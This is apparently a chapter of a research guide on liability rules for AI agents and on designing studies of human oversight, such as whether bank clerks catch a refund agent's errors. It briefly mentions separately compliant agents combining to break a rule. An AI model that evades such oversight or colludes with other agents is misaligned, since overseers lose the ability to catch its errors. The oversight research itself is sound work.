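Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose an extra ledger check would cost the refund bank £30,000 a year and prevent 400 wrongful refusals that each do £100 of harm, or £40,000 in all. If every injured customer claimed, both rules would give the bank a reason to add the check. Without it, a court applying negligence would probably find the bank careless, and under strict liability the bank would owe the £40,000 regardless.

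Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the harm that remains after a firm has taken reasonable care. If 600 wrongful refusals still occur each year, a careful bank pays nothing for them under negligence. Under strict liability it pays £60,000, so it would hand the hardest claims to clerks if that cost less. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that both rules make firms careful, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to undertake. Strict liability also spares the injured person from proving what a reasonable firm would have done, which is difficult while there is no settled standard of care for agents and the firm holds the records.

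Neither rule works well if few people claim. If only one in five refused customers claims, the £30,000 check saves the bank £8,000 in compensation, so the bank has no financial reason to buy it. For small, widespread harms, a supervisor that makes the bank find and repay everyone affected therefore deters the bank more than lawsuits do.

Negligence liability can also distort the judgement of the professionals who review an agent's work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The verdicts were hypothetical, but a radiologist who knew of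 them might follow a doubtful flag to avoid liability.

A draft Utah bill of 24 November could add to that pressure. It presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer. For systems that act before any clinician reviews the output, the draft treats everyone who controls the system as a health care provider, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable it. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, which would largely solve the many hands problem for the patient. The liability is still for malpractice, so the patient would presumably have to show substandard care.

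The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker cannot exclude its liability by contract. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it could help an injured patient but not a customer who has only lost £84.

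Even strict liability gives a vendor little reason to take care if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, and a £50,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth buying because the expected harm is £100,000. But the start-up can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is £10,000 and it saves money by doing nothing. Compulsory insurance corrects this if the insurer can see whether the vendor has taken the precaution and cuts the premium by more than the precaution costs. If every vendor pays the same premium, victims are compensated but vendors gain nothing by being careful.

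| Rule | Effect on the deploying firm | Effect on the vendor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Takes the precautions a court would expect | Little, unless a contract or court makes it pay | The injured person must prove carelessness |
| Strict liability | Also limits how much it delegates | Strong if the rule covers vendors and they can pay | May discourage useful agents; weak if few people claim |
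| Compulsory insurance | Depends on how the premium reflects its controls | Makes a small vendor face losses larger than its assets | Insurers have little data for setting premiums |

The existing duty to repay regardless of fault is probably enough for the refund agent if the FCA makes the bank look for customers who never complained. An agent that prescribes can cause harm that costs far more than its vendor can pay, so the case for strict liability with compulsory insurance is stronger there. Utah requires insurance but lets companies self-insure. A self-insured start-up could still be unable to pay a badly injured patient, unless the state also makes it set aside enough money to do so.

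## Choosing a research question that existing evidence leaves open

Several of the disputes above depend on numbers that nobody has published, such as the share of an agent's errors that clerks miss, or how often certified agents fail compared with uncertified ones. Before collecting such a number, a researcher should check whether another field has already measured it under a different name.

### Searching for the outcome

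Searching for the outcome works better than searching for "human oversight of AI agents", which returns many frameworks but few measurements. For example, a search for errors that inspectors miss when nearly everything they inspect is sound leads to two decades of experiments on X-rays and airport baggage. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Similarly, nobody has compared the harm caused by certified and uncertified agents, but insurers and economists have compared cyber incidents at firms with and without security controls. A question is still open if none of this work measured the outcome under the conditions that matter to the decision.

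The researcher should then ask which result would change what a firm or supervisor does. Suppose the invented refund agent handles 2,000 claims a day and gets four wrong, and clerks spend 100 hours a day reviewing every claim. If the clerks catch 70% of the errors, the bank spends about 36 hours per error caught and might keep the reviews. If they catch 20%, it spends 125 hours per error caught and would probably move the clerks to contested refusals. A survey of how much the clerks trust the agent would not help the bank choose.

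Six questions pass both tests.

| Question | Missing measurement | Who holds the data | Feasible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does human approval catch agents' errors when errors are rare? | Share of known errors that working reviewers catch over months, at realistic error rates | Deploying firms | A doctorate |
| Does certification predict fewer incidents? | Incidents per decision at certified agents and similar uncertified ones | Insurers, certifiers and deploying firms | A funded consortium |
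| Do named-manager duties change how firms deploy agents? | Changes to launch dates, permissions and limits that managers made because of the duty | Deploying firms and their supervisors | A doctorate |
| Can supervisory agents replace human sampling? | Errors caught, errors missed and false alarms for both, on the same cases | Researchers can create it | A master's thesis |
| When do separately compliant agents break a rule together? | How often the joint outcome breaks a rule while every agent passes its own check | Each firm holds a part | Only an authority with legal access |
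| Does telling customers about oversight make their trust better founded? | Reliance on good and bad agents, with and without the information | Researchers can create it | A master's thesis |

### Human approval when errors are rare

The answer would affect many firms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The nearest field evidence comes from programming. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents may have improved. The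 researchers lean towards carelessness but could not settle the question because they had no measure of whether the code was correct.

Laboratory studies have that measure, but their errors are far too common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) put defects in four of each participant's six programming tasks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a failure the software had flagged, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest a warning's effect on attention can fade quickly.

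*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes of seven students appeared to miss even more. Adding a second clerk to each claim might therefore help less than a bank expects.

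The main obstacle is that seeding errors makes them less rare. If the refund agent makes four errors a day, ten seeded errors a day would more than triple the rate that clerks see. Telling clerks how they did on seeded errors could also improve the performance that the bank is trying to measure. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues showed people practice images with the right answers, and those whose practice set was half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells elsewhere. A doctoral student could seed a few errors over many months at one willing firm. That would take too long for a master's thesis, but a master's student could run a laboratory version with a simulated queue of claims.

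### Certificates and incidents

Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for basic computer security, is the best available analogue. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), cites a finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy. A government speech the day it was published, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, put the figure at 92%. Neither figure shows that the certificate prevented claims. Certified organisations told the evaluators they would probably have adopted the controls anyway.

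The bias can also run the other way. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found that Israeli firms with more precautions reported more incidents, partly because firms buy protection after an attack. To correct for this, the researchers used data on whether each firm had fully implemented a government directive issued before the incidents. After the correction, more precautions were associated with fewer incidents. For the riskiest large firms, adopting six basic precautions lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The correction assumes that firms that followed the directive were not safer for other reasons, which is debatable because such firms are probably more careful in general. The survey also left out finance and health care.

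An insurer setting a premium needs to know only whether certified agents have fewer losses, but a supervisor considering compulsory certification needs to know whether the certificate causes the difference. A study should also separate types of certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as certification of an audited process, and a certificate of that kind may predict incidents less well than one based on a test of the agent itself.

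Selection bias is the main obstacle, and there are still few certified agents to compare. The work needs a consortium because no single insurer, certifier or bank has records of enough incidents, and each would want a contract before sharing its records.

### Named managers

Research on executive accountability predates AI agents. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations under Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime. It found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. In Britain, Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports similar results from a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banking institutions, though the banks' own trade association ran the survey. Interviews described on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) were more mixed.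 Some interviewees saw clearer records of decisions, while others saw managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk.

A manager who says she is more careful may not have changed anything about an agent. Researchers still need dated records of such changes, showing, for example, that an executive postponed a launch, or lowered an agent's payment cap after asking for test results.

The main obstacle is the lack of a comparison group, because the Senior Managers Regime has covered every British bank since 2016. The FCA's November statement on agents offers a date for a before-and-after comparison. In it, the FCA tells firms to identify which of an agent's activities need authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). But the FCA issued the statement only weeks after *AI in financial services* (2026), its collection of good and poor practice, and agents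 were improving throughout. It is also unclear how much the rules changed. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, with clarification to follow, and a lawyer in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) complains that the FCA's examples do little to clarify what it expects.

A better comparison might be between two offices of one international bank that use the same agent, one in London and the other in a country without such a regime. A doctoral student could do this with interviews and approval records. The Australian researchers obtained interviews at 15 organisations, but approval records are more sensitive, so the student would need a bank's agreement before starting. The study would explain how the duty affects decisions at a few banks, but could not estimate its average effect.

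### Supervisory agents and human samples

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes. It cites a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. The refund bank should take omissions seriously, because an agent that never searched for an earlier refund leaves no false statement for an overseer to find.

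People and AI reviewers may miss different errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and human auditors agreed on 86%. A further check of the disagreements found mistakes by both the agent and the humans. The simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* favoured keeping ordinary review alongside the AI, but it assumed the AI's detection rate instead of measuring it. A thesis could measure that rate for one task.

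The thesis would also have to count false alarms, which Litvak did not. A program that flagged every sentence would catch every false statement but be useless. The overseer's instructions need care too, because an overseer told to expect few errors may check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more of a draft when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

The main obstacle is getting a reliable answer key. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and human labels can be wrong. Agreement between several versions of one model does not solve this because it is not independent evidence, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) acknowledges of its own test. The question still suits a master's thesis because a student can plant errors in invented claims and run both kinds of review without a firm's permission. A bank would have to repeat the test on its own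 claims before it dismissed any reviewers.

### Agents that break a rule together

The lending simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues showed that such failures are possible, but nobody knows how common they are. The researchers list four causes that a study could separate: agents may react to the same signal, pass information through shared memory, learn to exploit each other's behaviour, or combine permissions that are harmless individually. Studying all four at once would be unmanageable, but a study of permissions could start with one bank's logs.

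A single bank's logs would miss failures that involve several firms. Comparing lists of suppliers would not be enough either, because members of the Bank of England's AI consortium noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can make firms' systems fail together even when the underlying models differ. The pooled, anonymised data that Kurshan and colleagues propose would help, but someone must first make firms' records comparable, and anonymising them may remove the data on customer groups needed to detect discrimination.

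The main obstacle is that competitors have good reasons not to show each other their records, and privacy law limits what they could share. Only an authority that can demand the data could answer the whole question. A doctoral student could study one bank, but finding no joint failures there would be weak evidence about the market as a whole.

### What customers are told

Customers' trust is better founded if they rely more on accurate agents than on faulty ones. Suppose a bank's notice that "our staff check this agent" raises the share of customers who accept the agent's decisions from 60% to 80%, whether the agent is accurate or faulty. The bank has gained trust, but its customers are no better at telling an accurate agent from a faulty one.

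Most of the available evidence concerns confidence. DSIT found that 79% of organisations with current or past Cyber Essentials certification believed the certification made their clients and customers more confident, but DSIT did not ask those customers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display of an agent's work raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closer to the right measure, because it used participants' bids to measure how far they would use an AI after seeing it make errors. It did not test what happens when people learn about oversight.

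A master's student could add that information to a similar experiment, with one accurate agent and one faulty one, and would not need a bank's data. The main obstacle is realism, because someone who risks a few dollars in an experiment may read a notice that a customer waiting for a refund would ignore.

### Data a researcher can get

Much of the public material describes what organisations chose to disclose. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), for example, collects 52 publicly reported incidents involving agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. Such a collection can show how agents fail but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents were running without an incident.

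| Source | What a researcher can use | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI pilots | Doctronic's signed agreement and summaries of its reports | Free online; the summaries omit individual cases |
| FCA testing schemes | Examples of good and poor practice | Free online; the FCA chose the examples |
| Incident collections | Descriptions of failures from news, security reports and research | Original reports are mostly free; no incident rates |
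| Bank of England and FCA survey | Totals for agent use and controls | Totals are public; a researcher would need the authorities' agreement to use firms' answers |
| US company filings | Statements about AI use, risks and incidents | Free from the securities regulator; only listed companies, in their own words |
| Consultation responses | Firms' descriptions of problems and preferred rules | Free where the authority or respondent publishes them; organisations with policy staff dominate |
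| Research data | Reviews of agents' code, blood-cell judgements and planted errors in papers | Free to download; none comes from a regulated firm's agent |

Before planning a thesis around the responses to NIST on agent identity, a researcher should confirm how many are public. Short consultations also favour organisations that already have a position. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) reports that its engagement paper was open for about four weeks.

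Researchers can sometimes use confidential data under supervision. Gandal and colleagues analysed anonymised answers in a secure room at Israel's statistics bureau, which released only results it had cleared. British authorities could offer access to their AI survey on the same terms. Researchers can use company filings without such an arrangement. Gong used public announcements of new agent capabilities to study how share prices reacted, although those reactions measure investors' expectations, not whether the agents worked.

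### Where the research agendas differ

Supervisors are most concerned about failures that spread. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that supervisors cannot keep overseeing each firm separately when firms share AI dependencies. The Bank of England's consortium has workshops on reliance on a few suppliers, novel high-impact uses, explainability, and the spread of shocks between firms. Some consortium members asked whether a kill switch at one firm could block payments across the financial system, a risk that a bank would not discover by rehearsing its own shutdown.

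NIST's priorities are more technical. Its planned demonstration project would show that identity and access controls for agents can be built, but not whether firms that use them harm fewer customers.

Academics come closest to asking whether controls work in practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose five stages of field research. One would compare their monitoring measure with simpler alarms, and another would test whether regular practice keeps human overseers competent after 6, 12 and 24 months. A bank that evaluates its own controls has an incentive to find that they work, so the researchers call for preregistration, outside academics who may publish any result, and access for regulators to the raw records. Gong focuses more on markets and asks how agent design affects volatility and systemic risk.

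Researchers studying joint failures would need official help the most, and they are also the most likely to get it because the question fits the supervisors' agenda. The consortium's workshops, NIST's project and the five-stage programme would not test whether certificates predict incidents or whether disclosure helps customers tell good agents from bad. A student with no special access could start on the disclosure question now.

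## Turning the question into a feasible study

The open questions above are too broad to study as they stand, and researchers often begin with an even broader one, such as "How do organisations establish trust in AI agents?" Almost any finding would fit that question, because it does not specify which organisations, whose trust, or what counts as establishing it. A researcher can make it answerable by choosing a sector, an agent's task, a mechanism, an outcome, a comparison and a period, though each choice leaves out something readers may care about.

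### Narrowing the question

| Narrowed by | Rewritten question | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | How do British retail banks establish trust in AI agents? | Hospitals and insurers, where licences and harms differ |
| Agent's task | How do British retail banks establish trust in agents that decide refund claims? | Agents that lend, trade or advise |
| Mechanism | Does review by clerks give a bank good grounds for relying on a refund agent? | Testing, monitoring, certificates and contracts |
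| Outcome | What share of a refund agent's errors do reviewing clerks catch? | Whether customers get a fair hearing |
| Comparison | Do clerks catch a larger share if they decide each claim before they see the agent's answer? | Whether review works better than a payment cap |
| Period | Do they catch a larger share during their first ten hours of reviewing? | Boredom, habit and lost skill, which develop over months |

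The third step replaces "trust" with "good grounds for relying". The fourth step makes the question measurable, because a researcher can count errors. The answer can't be a plain no until the fifth version.

The order of the steps can depend on the researcher's access. A researcher who already has access to a hospital should start from that hospital, while one with no access should choose the mechanism and outcome first and then look for any firm that has them. The second row of the table may be hard to study in practice, because few firms in the British survey described earlier expected to let agents make payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. A researcher may have to ask real clerks to review a simulated agent instead.

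### Choosing a method

The first two versions of the question are about what banks do, so a researcher can begin by analysing the documents they publish. This is cheap, requires no permission and lets other people check every judgement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which records the features of deployed agents from public information, is a good model. It marks a feature "None found" if its researchers found no information about it, and "None" only if they confirmed it was absent. The distinction matters because a bank that publishes nothing about reviewing refunds may still have 15 clerks reviewing them.

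Researchers can also use documents to check whether a proposal fits the rules. Kang compared the tiered scheme for overseeing coding agents with Thailand's policy and concluded that the scheme addresses 9 of 10 applicable areas. This comparison relies on Kang's own reading of the policy and doesn't show whether reviewers who follow the scheme catch more faults.

Interviews can uncover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why a risk team blocked a launch. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water organisations about informal use of AI at work. Three researchers coded the first six interviews together so they would apply the same categories to the rest. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of agents in health care, each interview began with participants defining agency, a sensible precaution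 because people use "agent" loosely.

Senior leaders may describe official policy when the researcher wants to know what staff actually do. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* reduced this problem by also interviewing people who reported to the accountable executives. Interviews still can't measure how many errors clerks miss, because the clerks don't know. They also give poor estimates of how common an opinion is. *VITAL* (2026) drew on 18 people chosen for their expertise in validating agents for drug development. Even if 18 people were a random sample and 12 of them agreed with a statement, the true share of experts who agree could be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) handled this better by first interviewing practitioners from four banks and two consultancies, then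 using their answers to design a survey.

A simulation shows what would follow if its assumptions were true. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* started from real records of US food assistance payments and compared two ways of directing staff to errors. In one, a statistical model ranked cases by risk. In the other, an AI flagged specific discrepancies. The simulation assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. An hour spent on flags therefore corrects

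*12 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 7.7 errors*

An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of success. Even if every part contained an error, an hour of ordinary checks would correct only about three. This helps explain why risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining both methods. The combination kept its advantage when the paper varied its assumptions, so the result can help decide whether a trial is worth paying for. The simulation assumed that an AI finds 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and only a trial could test that.

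Researchers can also build a small simulated firm and cause failures in it that no bank would permit. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) had agents process orders in a simulated company, logged 371 cases and asked 18 practitioners whether an analysis of the logs was useful. Their ratings do not show that the analysis would prevent a failure, however.

A change in the rules can reveal cause and effect without an experiment, but a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses an average of 20 claims per 1,000 in the six months before a new rule and 14 in the six months after. If the rate was already falling by one claim per 1,000 each month, it would have averaged 14 without the rule. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the earlier trend, and describes stronger designs that add a comparison group the change did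 not affect.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies this to US state laws on AI in election campaigns. It compares candidates in a state before and after the state's law took effect, and also compares them with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Because some laws took effect partway through a year, it uses the date of each election to determine which candidates the law covered.

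From 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required American banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* used the size thresholds to compare affected banks with others and found that neither requirement had a causal effect on bank risk. Researchers who study named-manager duties should take seriously the possibility that those duties also have no effect, although a bank's overall risk is a much broader outcome than an agent's errors.

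An experiment with seeded errors is the best method for the final version of the refund question. The researcher knows where every error is, and random assignment can show whether a way of reviewing causes more of them to be found. The main weakness is that seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. Litvak adds that using equal numbers of each type of error may overrepresent the obvious types. A second research group seeded errors in papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of them, almost the same share as the best system in Litvak's test. The similar results suggest that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it is realistic.

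### A worked experiment

The experiment tests whether reviewers catch more of the refund agent's errors, 80% instead of 70%, when they decide each claim before seeing the agent's answer. Each reviewer gets 200 invented claims, and the agent's answer is wrong in 20 of them. The researcher randomly assigns reviewers to two groups. The first group sees the evidence and the agent's answer together, then accepts or overturns the answer. The second group records its own decision first, then sees the agent's answer and makes a final decision.

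The closest existing model comes from criminal justice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three invented defendants with advice from a supposed AI system, which was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that defendant before seeing the advice, 66.2% were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. Both groups could then confirm or change their judgments. By then the first group had also seen the wrong advice, and only 43.2% of them were correct, compared with 34.2% of the group that saw the advice first. This final difference could easily be due to chance.

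The refund experiment must therefore measure the final decision, which determines whether the bank pays. Measuring only the first decision might favour a method whose benefit disappears once the clerk sees the agent's answer. Medical evidence also gives reason for caution about how much the order matters. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

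The researcher should also count how many correct answers reviewers overturn. In the second group, the two recorded decisions show when a clerk gives up a correct answer and when a clerk keeps a wrong one despite correct advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) also counted the latter in a study of 46 people who diagnosed invented patients. If a person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

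**Sample size.** The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of seeded errors needed in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 291*

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two chances. The formula treats every seeded error as independent, but a careful clerk will catch most of the 20 and a careless one will miss many. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 errors per reviewer, the sample must grow by a factor called the design effect:

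*1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9*

Each group then needs about 844 seeded errors, which takes 43 reviewers per group, or 86 in all. The correlation is a guess until it is measured in a pilot. If it were 0.2, each group would need 70 reviewers. The size of the improvement the study is designed to detect matters even more, because detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 181 reviewers per group.

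The refund bank employs only 15 clerks. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 30 people, however many seeded errors each person sees. A crossover design, in which every clerk works both ways in random order, could reduce the total to about 14 because it compares each clerk's results from both ways of working. That figure assumes that the method helps every clerk about equally and that clerks who have learned to decide first can stop doing so. Either assumption could be wrong, so the researcher should recruit from several banks if possible.

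Reviewing 200 claims at three minutes each takes ten hours. The 86 reviewers would therefore spend 860 hours, which costs £34,400 at £40 an hour. Making the seeded errors rarer would raise the cost, because each reviewer would have to read more sound claims to encounter 20 errors.

| Share of claims with a seeded error | Claims per reviewer | Hours per reviewer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 500 | £1,720,000 |
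| 2% | 1,000 | 50 | £172,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 10 | £34,400 |
| 20% | 100 | 5 | £17,200 |

These figures leave out the cost of replacing dropouts and preparing a reliable answer key. If one reviewer in ten drops out, the researcher must recruit 96 people, which adds £4,000 at the 10% rate. If everyone sees the same 20 errors, the result may apply only to those errors, so it is better to draw each person's set from a pool of 1,000 claims with 100 errors. To prepare the answer key, two senior clerks would each spend eight minutes on every claim in the pool, which would add about £10,700.

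The largest omission is the extra time clerks need to decide before seeing the agent's answer. At the earlier assumption of about eight minutes a claim, the second group would take 1,147 hours instead of 430, and the total cost of reviewers would rise from £34,400 to about £63,000. The extra time also makes the result harder to interpret, because clerks may catch more errors simply by looking for longer. Giving both groups the same time would isolate the effect of deciding first. However, letting clerks work at their own pace would be more useful to a bank, provided the researcher also reports the time taken, because it tests the policy the bank would adopt.

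Before spending any of this, the researcher should check that a positive result could change a decision. Five extra minutes per claim cost £3.33. If the agent is wrong in 2% of claims and deciding first catches another 10% of those errors, the bank pays about £1,670 to catch one more error in every 500 claims. No bank would pay that to correct an £84 refund, but it might pay it to stop a wrong £3,000 card payment, and a clinic might well pay it to catch an error with a blood thinner. The researcher should therefore use large disputes or find a partner whose errors cost more.

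### How the frequency of errors changes vigilance

Seeding errors in 20% of claims would halve the cost of the reviewers' time, but it would also make errors ten times as common as in the claims of an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. This difference matters because of the prevalence effect described earlier.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of the evidence on that effect. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search experiments. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. In some experiments, making targets rarer was enough to raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

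The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible results also lacked usable data. Reading a refund claim is different from scanning an image, so the effect may differ as well. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent.

Seeded errors can cause the change by themselves. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for targets that appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, then added 50 trials that always contained one. In an experiment with 81 participants, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. That gain is more than half the effect the refund experiment looks for. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*,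 airport X-ray software inserts fake threats so that screeners detect more of the extremely rare real ones.

Both groups in the refund experiment see errors equally often, so the comparison between them is fair. But both detection rates will probably be higher than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, and the benefit of deciding first might be larger or smaller there. A bank should therefore not use the 70% or 80% figure in its own risk calculations.

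The type of seeded error also matters. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the type of target that appeared most often in the added trials. Detection of the other type rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If a researcher seeds mostly duplicate refunds, clerks may get better at spotting those but not wrongful refusals. This is another reason to include wrongful refusals and omitted searches among the seeded errors.

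Feedback can make people more or less vigilant. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the added trials, all of which contained a target, and accuracy was higher with feedback. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, the practice images that reduced misses also increased false alarms. The simplest option for the refund experiment is to give no feedback until the end.

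A 10% rate is a reasonable compromise for a first study. A separate group of reviewers working at 2% could show how much detection falls, but a group of 20 would cost £40,000 and could reliably detect only a fall of about 13 percentage points or more. A researcher also can't simply adjust the result using older studies, because most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of trials, and very few went below 1%.

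Using a bank's live queue would be a cheaper way to get realistic frequencies, because the bank already pays clerks to review the real claims. At three minutes each, the 1,720 seeded claims would take 86 hours to review and cost £3,440, not counting the extra time for clerks who decide first. However, the study would depend much more on the bank.

### Checking that the study can finish

One manager's support is not enough to get access. The head of refunds controls the clerks' time, but the second line, the data protection team and the people who manage the supplier's contract may each be able to stop the study. The contract may also restrict publishing test results. Firms told the Bank of England that data protection assessments and supplier negotiations delay their own AI projects, so an outside researcher should expect similar delays. It is much easier to ask for ten hours of each clerk's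 time and no customer data than for access to the live queue. Before building the test claims, the researcher should get written agreement from everyone who could stop the study.

Confidentiality has to protect the clerks as well as the bank. If managers can see individual scores, the experiment becomes a performance test, and clerks will work unusually hard or refuse to take part. The university can hold the scores under code numbers and give the bank only group results. In a team of 15, even a phrase such as "a clerk with 20 years' experience" may identify someone. The researcher can offer interviewees the Chatham House Rule, which the Bank of England used at its roundtables. The rule lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

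The main ethical problem is that warning clerks about seeded errors may make them more vigilant. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) invited its 46 physicians to evaluate a decision-support tool without telling them that some of its answers were wrong. Withholding that information makes behaviour more natural, but participants then consent to a different study from the one they take part in. The researcher could instead tell clerks that some claims are tests without saying which or how many, then explain everything afterwards and let them withdraw their results. An ethics committee should approve the wording before recruitment starts. The researcher should do the recruiting, because clerks may find it hard to refuse their own manager.

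No customer can lose money in a study that uses only invented claims. A live study must cancel payments on seeded claims and ensure the extra work doesn't delay urgent refunds past their legal deadline. It also needs a rule for stopping early, for example if one group starts wrongly refusing far more real customers than the other.

The contract should settle publication rights before anyone knows the result. A bank can reasonably ask for 30 days to remove customer data and trade secrets, but it should have no veto over the findings. Registering the hypothesis and analysis in advance makes later changes visible. Von Felten and colleagues did this, then disclosed that they had added a variable and left some planned hypotheses out of the paper. The researcher should also specify what result would count against the idea, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues do by listing the conditions under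 which a firm should narrow or reject their design.

The supplier may update the model partway through the study. In a laboratory version, the researcher can save the agent's answers beforehand and show every reviewer the same ones. In a live version, both groups should work during the same weeks, so that an update affects them equally, and the bank should log the model version for each claim. *Agent Behavior Mining* ran all its agents on one model, GPT-4.1, which kept its cases comparable but left open whether agents on other models would behave the same way.

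Finally, the researcher needs a fallback that does not depend on the bank, and a date for switching to it. If the bank has not signed by the end of the third month, for instance, the researcher can give the same invented claims to former claims handlers or people recruited online. At £12 an hour, the 860 hours would cost £10,320. The study would lose the clerks' experience and accountability, but it could still show whether the order of decisions matters for this task.

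A student without time even for that can reanalyse published data, which requires no access to a firm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions to test a procedure that nobody in those studies had followed. A person and an AI decide separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when people received AI advice in the usual way, although the second person was needed in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. That last result should matter most to a bank that wants its clerks to catch the agent's errors.
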